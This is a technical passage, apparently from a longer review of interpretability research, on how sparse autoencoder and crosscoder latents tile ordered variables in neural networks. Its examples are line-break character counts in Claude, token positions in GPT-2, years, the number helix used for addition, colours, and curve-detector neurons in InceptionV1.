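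The choice of inputs matters more than it does for clustering. A fixed sentence, like those Bhalla and colleagues use, keeps everything except the variable constant, but a latent that responds to temperature in a weather report may not respond to it in a recipe. Averaging over varied text better shows what a latent does in general, provided that the text's other properties do not change along with the variable.

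Binning by one variable can also miss latents that help represent it. The hub of the weekday cluster fires on all seven days, so its tuning curve may be nearly flat, even though the other latents are hard to interpret without it. Researchers also have to notice a variable such as scientific uncertainty before they can label it. After finding it through clustering, they can write sentences with known degrees of uncertainty and check whether the latents' tuning curves cover the range.

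## Latents for position in a text

Position is easy to label, because a program can count the characters or tokens before any point in a text. Researchers have measured tuning curves for position in several models this way, and in a few they have also tested whether the model uses the underlying curve. In the most detailed study, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in fixed-width text.

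### Wrapped text and the crosscoder

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines in this document are, and how long the next word is. The model receives only a sequence of token numbers, with no indication of how many characters each token has.

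In one of the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46.

The systematic measurements used a collection of prose with all line breaks removed and new ones inserted so that each line ended at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20, and so on up to 150. Claude adapts to each of these widths, and by the third line it predicts the breaks in the right places with high probability.

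The latents come from the 10-million-latent crosscoder introduced earlier. Each latent in a crosscoder has one strength but a separate decoder direction for every layer it helps to reconstruct, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*). In the weakly causal version that Gurnee and colleagues used, a latent's encoder reads one layer, and its decoder reconstructs that layer and all later ones. Within each layer, the reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, as in an ordinary SAE.

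Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten latents in the first two layers with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly along the line. The curves overlap, so two latents are active for most counts. Latents that respond later in the line have wider receptive fields, so the group distinguishes neighbouring positions less sharply towards the end of a long line than near its start. The researchers compare the latents to place cells on a one-dimensional track, and note that representations of number in animal brains widen in a similar way.

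### Four descriptions of the character count

The latents are one of four ways in which Gurnee and colleagues describe the same representation:

| Description | What indicates the character count |
|---|---|
| Ten latents | Which latents fire, and how strongly |
| Six-dimensional subspace | The activation's coordinates in the subspace |
| Curve | The point on the curve nearest to those coordinates |
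| 150 probes | The probability that the probes assign to each count |

They obtained the subspace by averaging the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and finding the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components account for 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated one. (A later section explains why the curve ripples like this.)

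The probes are 150 simple classifiers, one for each count, that read the activation directly. After layer 1, their root-mean-square error is five characters, as mentioned earlier. A single linear regression on the same activations has an R² of 0.985. If each line contributes its positions evenly, the counts in this text have a standard deviation of about 33 characters, so the regression's root-mean-square error is about four characters. One direction therefore predicts the count about as well as the 150 classifiers do. The counts could still lie on a curve such as a helix, which also has an axis along which position rises steadily.

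To check that the latents describe the curve, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed every activation from the ten latents alone and averaged these reconstructions for each count. The averages closely follow the original curve, with small kinks near the latents' decoder directions.

A simplified case shows where the kinks come from. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the decoder directions of three neighbouring latents. As the count moves from the centre of the first tile to the centre of the second, suppose that the first latent's strength falls like a cosine and the second's rises like a sine:

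x̂ = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, with φ going from 0° to 90°

With these strengths, the reconstruction follows an arc from d₁ to d₂ that bulges outwards. This fits a curved manifold better than the straight line it would follow if the two strengths always added up to one. The reconstruction reaches d₂ moving in the direction −d₁. There the first latent switches off, the third switches on, and the reconstruction leaves in the direction d₃. The path has a kink at d₂ unless −d₁ and d₃ point the same way. Real tuning curves have softer edges and sometimes three latents are active, which makes the kink smaller.

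This comparison uses averages, so it shows that the latents reproduce the shape of the curve but not how accurately they place individual tokens.

The latents also helped Gurnee and colleagues earlier in the project, when they were identifying which variables to study. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they didn't know which variables to look for. For example, they had not separated the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to represent the width only on line-break tokens. Once they had identified these variables using the latents, the curve gave a simpler description, with less of what they call a "complexity tax".

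### Testing whether Claude uses the curve

A probe can decode information that the model does not use, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the activations. In the first experiment, they set the leading principal components of the count to zero at one early layer. Claude's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same dimension.

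In the second experiment, they changed the count that the model perceives. With μ_c for the average activation at count c, they replaced the activation a at the end of the aluminum prompt with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

and repeated this for a range of values of c. They made the change at three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, with a count six characters lower for the first of the two. Changing only the six coordinates in the subspace was enough to alter whether Claude predicted a line break.

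Both experiments are evidence that Claude uses the subspace, and the second also supports the layout of counts within it. Neither experiment isolates a single latent, and the results would be the same if the borders between tiles were elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by changing the prompt rather than editing activations. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some of the heads involved in counting attend from one line break to the previous one. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" can mark a new starting point, and these heads attend to it instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which Claude had originally given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that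 drew more attention away from the line break also tended to change the prediction more.

A model that learns line breaking from scratch appears to start using the character-count curve as it forms. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model on synthetic text with one line width. Removing the character-count subspace had no effect early in training, but it hurt performance more as the curve took shape. The model began to break lines accurately at about the same time.

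### How attention heads find the end of a line

To decide when to break a line, Claude has to compare the count with the line width. Each line-break token activates latents from a separate group, which tiles the width of the line that the token ends. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the count with this width and called them boundary heads.

An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies each earlier token's activation by another matrix to get a key. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. In a boundary head, the query encodes the character count i, and the key of a line-break token encodes the line width k.

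If each quantity were a single number along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. It would simply grow with the count and would not single out the end of the line. Now suppose that both quantities lie on a circle, at angles ωi and ωk. The head can rotate one circle against the other by a fixed angle ωε, which makes the dot product proportional to

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This is largest when exactly ε characters remain, for any line width, provided the circle is large enough that the full range of counts does not wrap around it. The real curves are more complicated, but the heads use the same principle. Before the head's matrices act on them, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and the best match is where the count equals the width (i = k). After the transformation, Gurnee and colleagues measured a best match of about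 1, at a count slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

One boundary head is not precise enough, because its output is similar at different distances. For example, the first head's output does not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Claude therefore uses several heads with different offsets. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 remaining characters, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs traces a curve along which the distances are evenly spaced. Two principal components capture 92% of the curve's variance, and intervening on the plane they span changes the line-break prediction.

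The boundary heads thus tile a variable too. Unlike the crosscoder's latents, they are part of Claude, so a dictionary's sparsity penalty cannot have caused their overlapping ranges. Claude also builds the character count by summing the outputs of several heads. Five important heads in the first layer each write roughly along a single ray, and their sum forms a curve. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Together the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads' outputs may influence where the crosscoder's tiles fall, but Gurnee and colleagues do not match individual heads to individual latents.

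Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a similar mechanism. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen asked the model for sentences of a given length and found three heads in layer 18 whose output grows as the sentence nears its end. One is most active relatively early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards and the third at the very end.

Dunefsky and colleagues studied the geometry using random strings of 5 to 49 characters, with earlier strings in the prompt setting the expected length. Target lengths in the heads' keys lie on one curve, and current positions in their queries lie on a similar one. For two of the heads, the curves line up so that each position best matches the target length equal to it. The third head is skewed and responds earlier. The heads also appear to help with tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, where the prompt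 doesn't state a target length. These results extend the findings about curves and heads to another model, but the experiments did not examine latents.

### Token positions in GPT-2

Earlier work on GPT-2 found tiles for a simpler quantity, a token's index in the input. GPT-2 learns one vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds the matching one to each token's own vector before the first layer, so it does not have to count tokens. These vectors form a helix, according to the LessWrong forum post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found neurons with various positional patterns, mostly in layers 0 to 2.

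In 2024, researchers looked for latents that represent position in an SAE with 24,576 latents for the input to GPT-2 small's first layer. Each activation there is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so they could run every combination of token and position through the SAE instead of sampling text. Only about 50 latents had a high average activation at any position. Most of these responded to a short range of neighbouring positions, and together they covered the part of the helix on which the SAE had trained.

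That part was 128 positions long, or about one latent for every two or three positions. Adjacent position vectors are so similar that a separate latent for each would add little. Claude's crosscoder has only ten latents for 150 characters, perhaps partly because Claude's character count is noisy, while GPT-2's position vectors give the index exactly. But the two dictionaries also differ in size, training data and sparsity, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

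The GPT-2 latents also stopped working beyond position 128, the end of the SAE's training range. Latents for early positions fired again, and the reconstruction error became very large. Latents for unrelated features also misfired, including one that normally responded to arrows but fired on the token "leep". GPT-2 has learned vectors for all 1,024 positions, so the failure came from the SAE rather than the model. Newer models generally don't add a learned vector for each position, so this case is mainly of historical interest.

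### Line position in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so later studies repeated the line-break experiment on models with public weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks. Models in the GPT-2 family predicted only 12% to 20% of them, while Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the largest GPT-2 model scored 19.7% and the much smaller Pythia-410m scored 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains.

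Models that did well generally had a clearer representation of position. A linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The probe worked best at later layers than in Claude, usually between the third and the eleventh.

Sinii and Balagansky then ranked the latents of public SAEs by how much their average activation varied with position. Llama and Gemma have latents with hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama that peaks near character 62 and one in Gemma near 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents spread over almost the whole line in both models. GPT-2's latents are less regular and respond most near the ends of the line. Automatically generated labels often did not indicate that a latent responded to position.

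This experiment is weaker than the one on Claude, partly because every line had the same maximum width, so the number of characters written almost determined the number remaining. A latent that peaks at character 140 could be responding to either count. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they used 28 line widths.

The other weakness is that Sinii and Balagansky tested reconstruction using only the selected latents' decoder directions. They projected the average activations onto the span of those directions, and the curve hardly changed in Llama and Gemma. As in the synthetic benchmark, this test is weaker than one that uses the latents' actual strengths, as the work on Claude did.

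They also did not intervene on the models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports such an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 5, three principal components contain 96.8% of the variance in the average activations for different counts, and the averages lie on a helix. Removing these components sharply increased the error in line breaks at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

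Todd and colleagues also tried to improve the helix. The original model misplaced line breaks by 13.5 characters on average. Fine-tuning on correct line breaks cut the error to 4.6. Fine-tuning to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on the model's output, cut it to 7.3. But when they copied the helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Llama's line breaks therefore depend on these coordinates, but noise in them does not by itself explain most of its mistakes. Fine-tuning must also have changed something outside the three coordinates.

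Models may represent other kinds of position along a single direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Some of them track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input. The paragraph latents do not respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, so they do not measure position in a line.

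Sun and colleagues found these latents by correlating the activation along each decoder direction with the rank order of distances. This method favours directions along which activations steadily rise or fall, and it can miss a latent that peaks in the middle. Ranking latents by variance finds both types. They can also occur together for the same variable, since a helix has an axis that rises steadily and coordinates that turn. A search for latents that steadily rise or fall therefore cannot rule out tiles.

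### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitude

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same pattern in other ordered variables. They used two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, but only the Gemma models had public SAEs. For each variable, they took the 20 latents whose average activation varied most between values. They called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if it rose or fell almost steadily.

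| Variable | Values | Selective latents, Gemma-2-2B | Selective latents, Gemma-2-9B | Monotonic latents (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 4, 5 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4, 4 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2, 1 |
| Size of a number | 0–8 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0, 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that latents tile bracket depth cleanly, indentation and table rows more weakly, and the size of numbers not at all. For indentation and rows, many of the latents respond to the first value (no indentation or the top row), and few respond to values in the middle.

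The result for bracket depth is less clear than the one for line position. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 is clearly separate. Bassi and Tomar's three example tuning curves show one latent for depth 0, one whose activation rises steadily with depth, and one that peaks at the greatest depth. They report other latents that peak at specific depths, but the difference between being inside and outside brackets could explain much of the pattern. Their probes for depth were correct on only 53% to 57% of new examples, compared with at least 99% in training.

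The measure of selectivity also makes the variables hard to compare. A latent that fires equally strongly on three neighbouring bracket depths out of eleven, and on no others, has a peak 3.7 times the mean of its tuning curve and counts as selective. A latent that fires in the same way on two of the six indentation levels has a peak exactly three times the mean and does not count. Indentation can therefore score lower even if its tiles are just as regular. Bassi and Tomar also excluded latents that fire on 5% of tokens or fewer, which could remove tiles for rare values.

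They suggest that clean curves appear when a model can compute a variable, such as bracket depth or table column, from the current token alone. But an opening bracket can occur at any depth, so the token alone does not determine the depth. The character count in Claude depends on every earlier token in the line, yet it has the clearest tiles of all these cases. Gurnee and colleagues also report groups of latents in Claude for particular rows and columns of tables. How often a model needs the variable in training, and how accurately it computes it, may matter more than whether the current token alone is enough to compute it.

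The size of numbers is the clearest failure. The tuning curves are erratic, and the average activations show no clear order and need four or five principal components to reach 90% of the variance. The absence of monotonic latents is not evidence of failure, because most tiles have a peak and so are not monotonic. The labels may be partly responsible for the failure, since they record only the power of ten. Many four-digit numbers in web text are years, so a latent for recent dates could look like a latent for numbers in the thousands.

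## Latents for years, numbers, colours and edge orientation

A latent for line position usually fires on one stretch of neighbouring values. People write years and numbers in decimal digits, so a latent for either may respond to a digit instead. Colours and edge orientations have no digits, and their latents look more like those in the hue example, which each cover an arc.

### Years by decade and last digit

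Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations in Llama-3.1-8B for 199 years, using sentences such as "The date is 1987", and plotted the tuning curves of the top ten latents in each SAE. Most SAEs had latents that fired on all years with the same last digit. Other latents carried information about the decade.

Suppose a simplified dictionary covers 200 years with 20 latents for decades and 10 for last digits. For 1987, the latent for the 1980s and the latent for years ending in 7 both fire. The decade latent leaves ten possible years and the digit latent leaves twenty, but only 1987 fits both. The dictionary needs 30 latents, compared with 200 if each year had its own, but two latents have to fire for each year instead of one.

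In this dictionary, neighbouring years such as 1989 and 1990 can have no latents in common, while 1987 and 1887 share one. Overlap between the real tuning curves should reduce this effect, but a latent's peaks may still be decades apart.

The split into decades and digits may partly come from how Llama tokenizes numbers. As Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) note in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Llama-3.1-8B has single tokens only for numbers up to 999. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, which holds the year's final digit, while the token before it identifies the decade. A latent that fires every ten years could therefore be a latent for the token "7". Three-digit years would be a useful test because a year such as 987 is a single token.

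The tokenizer is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-2 has single tokens for most recent years, yet some of its year latents respond to the beginnings or ends of decades.

Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations along the years curve and measured how the model's answer to "which year is it?" changed. They tracked only the tokens "17" to "21", presumably the first two digits of a year, so this experiment did not test the last digit. They chose ten latents per SAE to plot, but the complete group is probably larger, since current SAEs spread such curves over many latents.

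### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how language models add two numbers between 0 and 99. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the problems correctly. They found similar representations of numbers in all three, but most of their detailed results are for GPT-J.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded the activations after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into repeating waves, showed strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also had a steady trend, and for the numbers from 0 to 99, their first principal component follows roughly a straight line.

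Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns in a formula for the activation of a number a:

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

The list in brackets has nine entries, and the fitted matrix C gives each one a direction in activation space. The first entry places the number on a line. The four cosine and sine pairs place it on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included the period of 100 partly because that pattern was strong and partly because people count in base ten. The formula describes an ordinary helix when it has one circle, and they call the version with four a generalized helix.

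The short periods make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart. On the circle with period 10, consecutive numbers are 36° apart. If 100 numbers were instead spaced evenly along a line as long as the circle's diameter, neighbours would be only about a thirtieth as far apart, and a little noise could change the number 36 to 37. Kantamneni and Tegmark have preliminary evidence that GPT-J would add much less accurately if it used only the line.

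To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on one problem and replaced the activation for the first number with the one the helix formula gives for a different number. They measured how much this raised the logit, the model's raw score, of the correct answer to the problem with the new number. The table compares the helix with the real activation for the new number and with two other approximations, each at its best layer.

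| Task | Real activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves more of the information the model uses than the principal components do. It preserves less for division and multiplication, so the activations probably contain further structure that matters for those two tasks. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no meaningful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone is unlikely to explain why it works.

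GPT-J appears to add by combining angles, much like adding hours on a clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Later layers build a helix for the sum and use it to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the exact step that combines the angles.

The inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J rise and fall with one of the two numbers or with the sum, and they follow the same periods, most often 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10 peaks once every ten numbers, like the latents for the last digit of a year. These neurons, like Claude's boundary heads, are part of the model itself, so their repeated peaks do not come from an SAE.

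### What latents for numbers could look like

Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula suggests how a dictionary could cover the numbers from 0 to 99, though they did not study SAE latents and the following calculation is not from their paper. A number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 depends only on its last digit, so ten latents, one for each last digit, can reproduce all three circles exactly with one latent active at a time.

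Ten more latents, one for each group of ten numbers such as 30 to 39, can account for most of the rest. Together with the digit latents, they reproduce the line exactly, since 37 is 30 plus 7. They also explain about 97% of the variance on the circle with period 100, because ten consecutive numbers cover only a tenth of the circle. So twenty latents, with two active at a time, would represent 100 numbers almost perfectly. If Llama represents years on a similar curve, an SAE could split them into decades and last digits even if the tokenizer did not.

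Measuring such latents requires the right bins. Bassi and Tomar binned numbers by power of ten when they found erratic tuning curves for number size. A latent for numbers ending in 7 would fire on about a tenth of two-digit numbers and a tenth of three-digit numbers. Its tuning curve would be nearly flat across these bins, so it would not rank among the latents they examined.

Tokenization also makes the size of a number harder to represent in Gemma. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Gemma-2-9B splits every number into single digits, so the model must combine several tokens to work out its size. The activations still contain some information about size. Bassi and Tomar predicted the power of ten from them with an R² of 0.54 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.55 in the larger one on examples outside the training set, compared with above 0.93 on the training examples. Other latents in these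 SAEs may tile the numbers by last digit, but this experiment would not have found them.

### Colours

For colours, Bhalla and colleagues used about 900 hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt had the form "The hex code … is for the color", and they recorded the activation at "color". This last token is the same in every prompt, so it cannot account for differences between colours, as the last token might in the case of years.

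The activations lie on the bowl-shaped surface of hue and lightness described earlier. To test whether Llama uses this surface, Bhalla and colleagues binned the colours by hue and found each bin's average position. They then moved the activation for one prompt step by step between these positions. The probabilities of colour names such as "red", "orange" and "yellow" changed smoothly. This is evidence that the surface affects the model's output, but the experiment did not test individual latents.

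The tuning curves of the latents are harder to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues say the latents show mixed selectivity across hue, a term neuroscientists use for units that respond to several properties or combinations of them. Plotting against hue alone may contribute to the apparent mixing. For example, a latent for dark blue would respond to only some of the colours in a blue bin, so its average response would depend on how many of them were dark.

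Peng and colleagues found clearer colour latents in their largest Gemini SAE. They ranked latents by how often they fired on a collection of hex codes and chose eight of the top 16. These eight seemed to respond to colour, not to patterns in the codes. Rarer colour latents may appear further down the ranking, so eight is not a full count.

Of the 765 distinct colours in the collection, Peng and colleagues kept 374 that were strongly saturated and neither very dark nor very pale. This selection makes differences in hue easier to see but provides little information about lightness. A heatmap shows each latent's activation with the colours in order of hue. The next section explains how to recover this order from the activations alone.

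Their evidence is this heatmap and plots of principal components. They do not measure how much of the hue circle the eight latents cover or how much neighbouring latents overlap. They also chose the latents by inspection, so the plots cannot show how often a colour-related latent responds to a single range of hues.

The same latents respond to colours in other forms. Gemini can embed images as well as text, so Peng and colleagues ran 116,261 artworks through the SAE, which they had trained only on text. For each latent, they show the five texts and five artworks with the highest activations. These examples suggest that the latents represent colour itself, not just hex notation. Because only the strongest examples are shown, they don't establish how reliably each latent responds to a colour in ordinary images.

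### Curve detectors in an image model

Researchers found a tiled variable among the neurons of an image model before they began training SAEs on language models. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network trained to classify images. The ten or so curve neurons mentioned earlier are in its layer 3b. Their orientations cover a full 360° because an arc that opens upwards differs from one that opens downwards.

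The main evidence is a set of tuning curves. When Cammarata and colleagues varied the orientation of curves in natural images, each neuron's activation peaked at one orientation and fell off on either side. As one neuron stopped firing, another started. They then drew artificial curves so that they could set the orientation and radius exactly. Some of the drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images.

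One neuron responds mainly to curves within about 45° of its preferred orientation and tends to be inhibited by curves further away. If all ten neurons had receptive fields of this width and were evenly spaced, two or three would fire for any curve. But tight curves activate a neuron over a wider range of orientations, because a tight arc itself contains more orientations.

To check that the neuron detects curves and not something that often appears with them, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. Nearly all the images that strongly activated the neuron contained curves. Weak activations were much more common and harder to interpret. When the researchers weighted each image by how strongly it activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the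 neuron misfire.

Curves are one example in InceptionV1, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another, a family of neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. Each neuron responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together they cover all 360°.

The curve neurons' tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in their coverage of orientations. One reason, according to Cammarata and colleagues, is that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and so do not fit neatly into the curve neuron family.

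In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to look for the missing orientations. She trained them on activations from five early layers. For the part of layer 3b that contains most curve detectors, the SAE had eight times as many latents as there were neurons. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. She tested both groups with the same kind of artificial curves and plotted their tuning curves around a circle. The plots include only some of the new latents, and she does not say how many she found in total.

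Gorton also examined a double curve neuron. Of the three latents that contributed most to it, two each responded to a single curve in one orientation, and the third responded to both. When she increased the sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the double latent fell and the maximum activations of the single-curve latents rose. This fits her view that the neuron combines two features and that the double latent is a failure of the SAE.

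The SAE may have missed some of the structure because it used only one branch of the layer, a group of neurons that share a filter size. Gorton later trained an SAE on all branches together. Curve latents were among those most concentrated in the original branch, but even the most concentrated latent had about a fifth of its positive weight in other branches.

Gorton thinks InceptionV1 represents the missing orientations with combinations of neurons, as superposition would predict. But an SAE can tile a circle that the network does not divide, so the new latents might instead be a product of the SAE alone. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing whether neurons in later layers respond specifically to the directions of the new latents.

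## What a group of latents shows about the underlying curve

An analyst who has found the latents for a variable still has to work out the shape of the curve they cover. The three ways to plot the curve can give different pictures of the same group. Even an accurate picture needs some interpretation, because part of the curve's shape comes from the small number of dimensions the network gives it, and part may come from which words tend to occur together in text.

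### Three ways to plot a group

Projection keeps only the part of the original activations that lies in the span of the group's decoder directions. Partial reconstruction decodes the group on its own, using both the latents' strengths and their decoder directions. Engels and colleagues used this method to find the weekday circle. A third method ignores the directions and treats each latent's strength as a coordinate, so a group of twelve latents gives points in twelve dimensions. In each case, the analyst then plots the first two or three principal components.

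Bhalla and colleagues tried all three methods on days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B, using the top three latents for each variable. Projection came closest to the shape of the full activations.

The hue example suggests why. Suppose an analyst has found only three of the eight latents, those centred at 0°, 45° and 90°. Their directions span the plane, so projection returns the whole circle. But the three latents fire only on hues between −45° and 135°. Hues between 0° and 90° activate two of them, and partial reconstruction places these hues roughly on the circle. Hues up to 45° outside that range activate only one, so on each side they lie on a straight line towards the centre. The remaining hues activate none of the three, so partial reconstruction places them at the centre, and the strengths also put them at a single point.

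Projection is limited because it takes the shape from the activations and never checks whether the latents fire. The prompts in this comparison varied in little besides the day or the colour, so even unrelated directions would have shown some structure. Projecting a circle onto three random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would give a tiny ellipse, and a plot that scales its axes to fit would make the ellipse look large. A projected curve therefore means little without the share of variance that the directions keep, which for three random directions averages about 3/4,096, or less than 0.1%.

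In ordinary text, projection also picks up any other features that overlap with the subspace. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a subspace represents only one variable, but they consider the assumption more reasonable for Claude's character count, because other features can less easily share the dimensions of a feature that is almost always active. Partial reconstruction removes much of this contamination but adds the encoder's errors.

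The latents' strengths show which values are close together, but not how far apart distant values are. Two hues that are 90° or more apart have no active latent in common, so their lists of strengths are at right angles whether the hues are 90° apart or opposite each other. Narrower tiles would lose this information at smaller separations, so what the strengths show about the curve depends partly on how finely the SAE tiles it.

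### Months and colours from strengths alone

Peng and colleagues used this third method on their Gemini SAE. They encoded the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31", including February 29, and kept only the strengths of twelve latents for months. The principal components of these strengths recovered a curve like the one in the full embeddings, which have 3,072 numbers each. The strengths of eight colour latents likewise recovered a curve like the one in the full embeddings of 374 colours.

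The calculation finds the order of the dates or hues without using any information about it, because neighbouring values activate some of the same latents and so have similar lists of strengths. Principal components place similar lists close together, and the angle around the resulting ring gives the order. If each month latent fired only on its own month, and always equally strongly, all months would be equally far apart and no order would appear. Some of the twelve latents must therefore respond to dates in more than one month.

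Peng and colleagues use the result to defend their theory that models build activations from one-directional features, since some researchers take circles as evidence against such theories. If an activation is f = Az, where z lists the features' strengths and the columns of A are their directions, any curve in f should also appear in z, because multiplying by a matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten a path but can't bend a straight one.

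For the same reason, the result is almost guaranteed whenever a group of latents reconstructs a curve well. It shows that one-directional features are enough to produce a ring, but not whether Gemini has separate month features or a continuous ring that the SAE has tiled. Peng and colleagues point out that their curves don't result from similar decoder directions. But the encoder computes each latent's strength from the embedding's position, so the March and April latents may overlap only because Gemini already places those months near each other.

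### Why the curves ripple

Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude, as the difference between two character counts grows, the cosine similarity of their average activations falls, turns negative and then becomes positive again. This pattern is called ringing. The latents' decoder directions and the probe directions also follow it, and the curve ripples when plotted in three dimensions. In a large enough space, a network could instead make each value similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all other values.

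A ring of twelve points is enough to show where ringing comes from. Suppose that each point should have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with all others. In the matrix of these similarities, each row is the row above shifted by one place. For any matrix of this kind, the principal directions are waves around the ring. A wave that completes k cycles has the weight

λₖ = 1 + cos(30°k)

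which gives 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for k from 0 to 6. Each wave from k = 1 to k = 5 needs two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Together with the constant wave (k = 0), an exact copy of the similarities takes 11 dimensions.

If only five are available, the best approximation keeps the waves with the largest weights, k = 0, 1 and 2. Point j is then at

(0.41, 0.56 cos 30°j, 0.56 sin 30°j, 0.50 cos 60°j, 0.50 sin 60°j)

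The first coordinate is the same for every point. The next two trace a circle, and the last two go round twice as fast, which adds the ripple. The table gives the similarities after scaling every point to length one.

| Dimensions kept | 1 step apart | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
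| 7 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three dimensions, the similarity only falls as distance increases. With five dimensions, it turns negative at three steps and is positive again at five steps, although the target similarity at all these distances was zero.

If the points were months, January and July would have a similarity of 0.15 in five dimensions, and January and April would have a similarity of −0.11. This difference comes entirely from the missing dimensions, not from the calendar. The similarities also depend on the choice of origin. Subtracting the average activation removes the first coordinate, which changes the similarity of January and July to −0.11. The sign of the similarity between two distant tiles is therefore not evidence about their meanings.

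Gurnee and colleagues give the general form of this construction and test how well it describes Claude. Waves explained at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice. They attribute the shortfall to the representation widening along the line, which evenly spaced waves don't capture.

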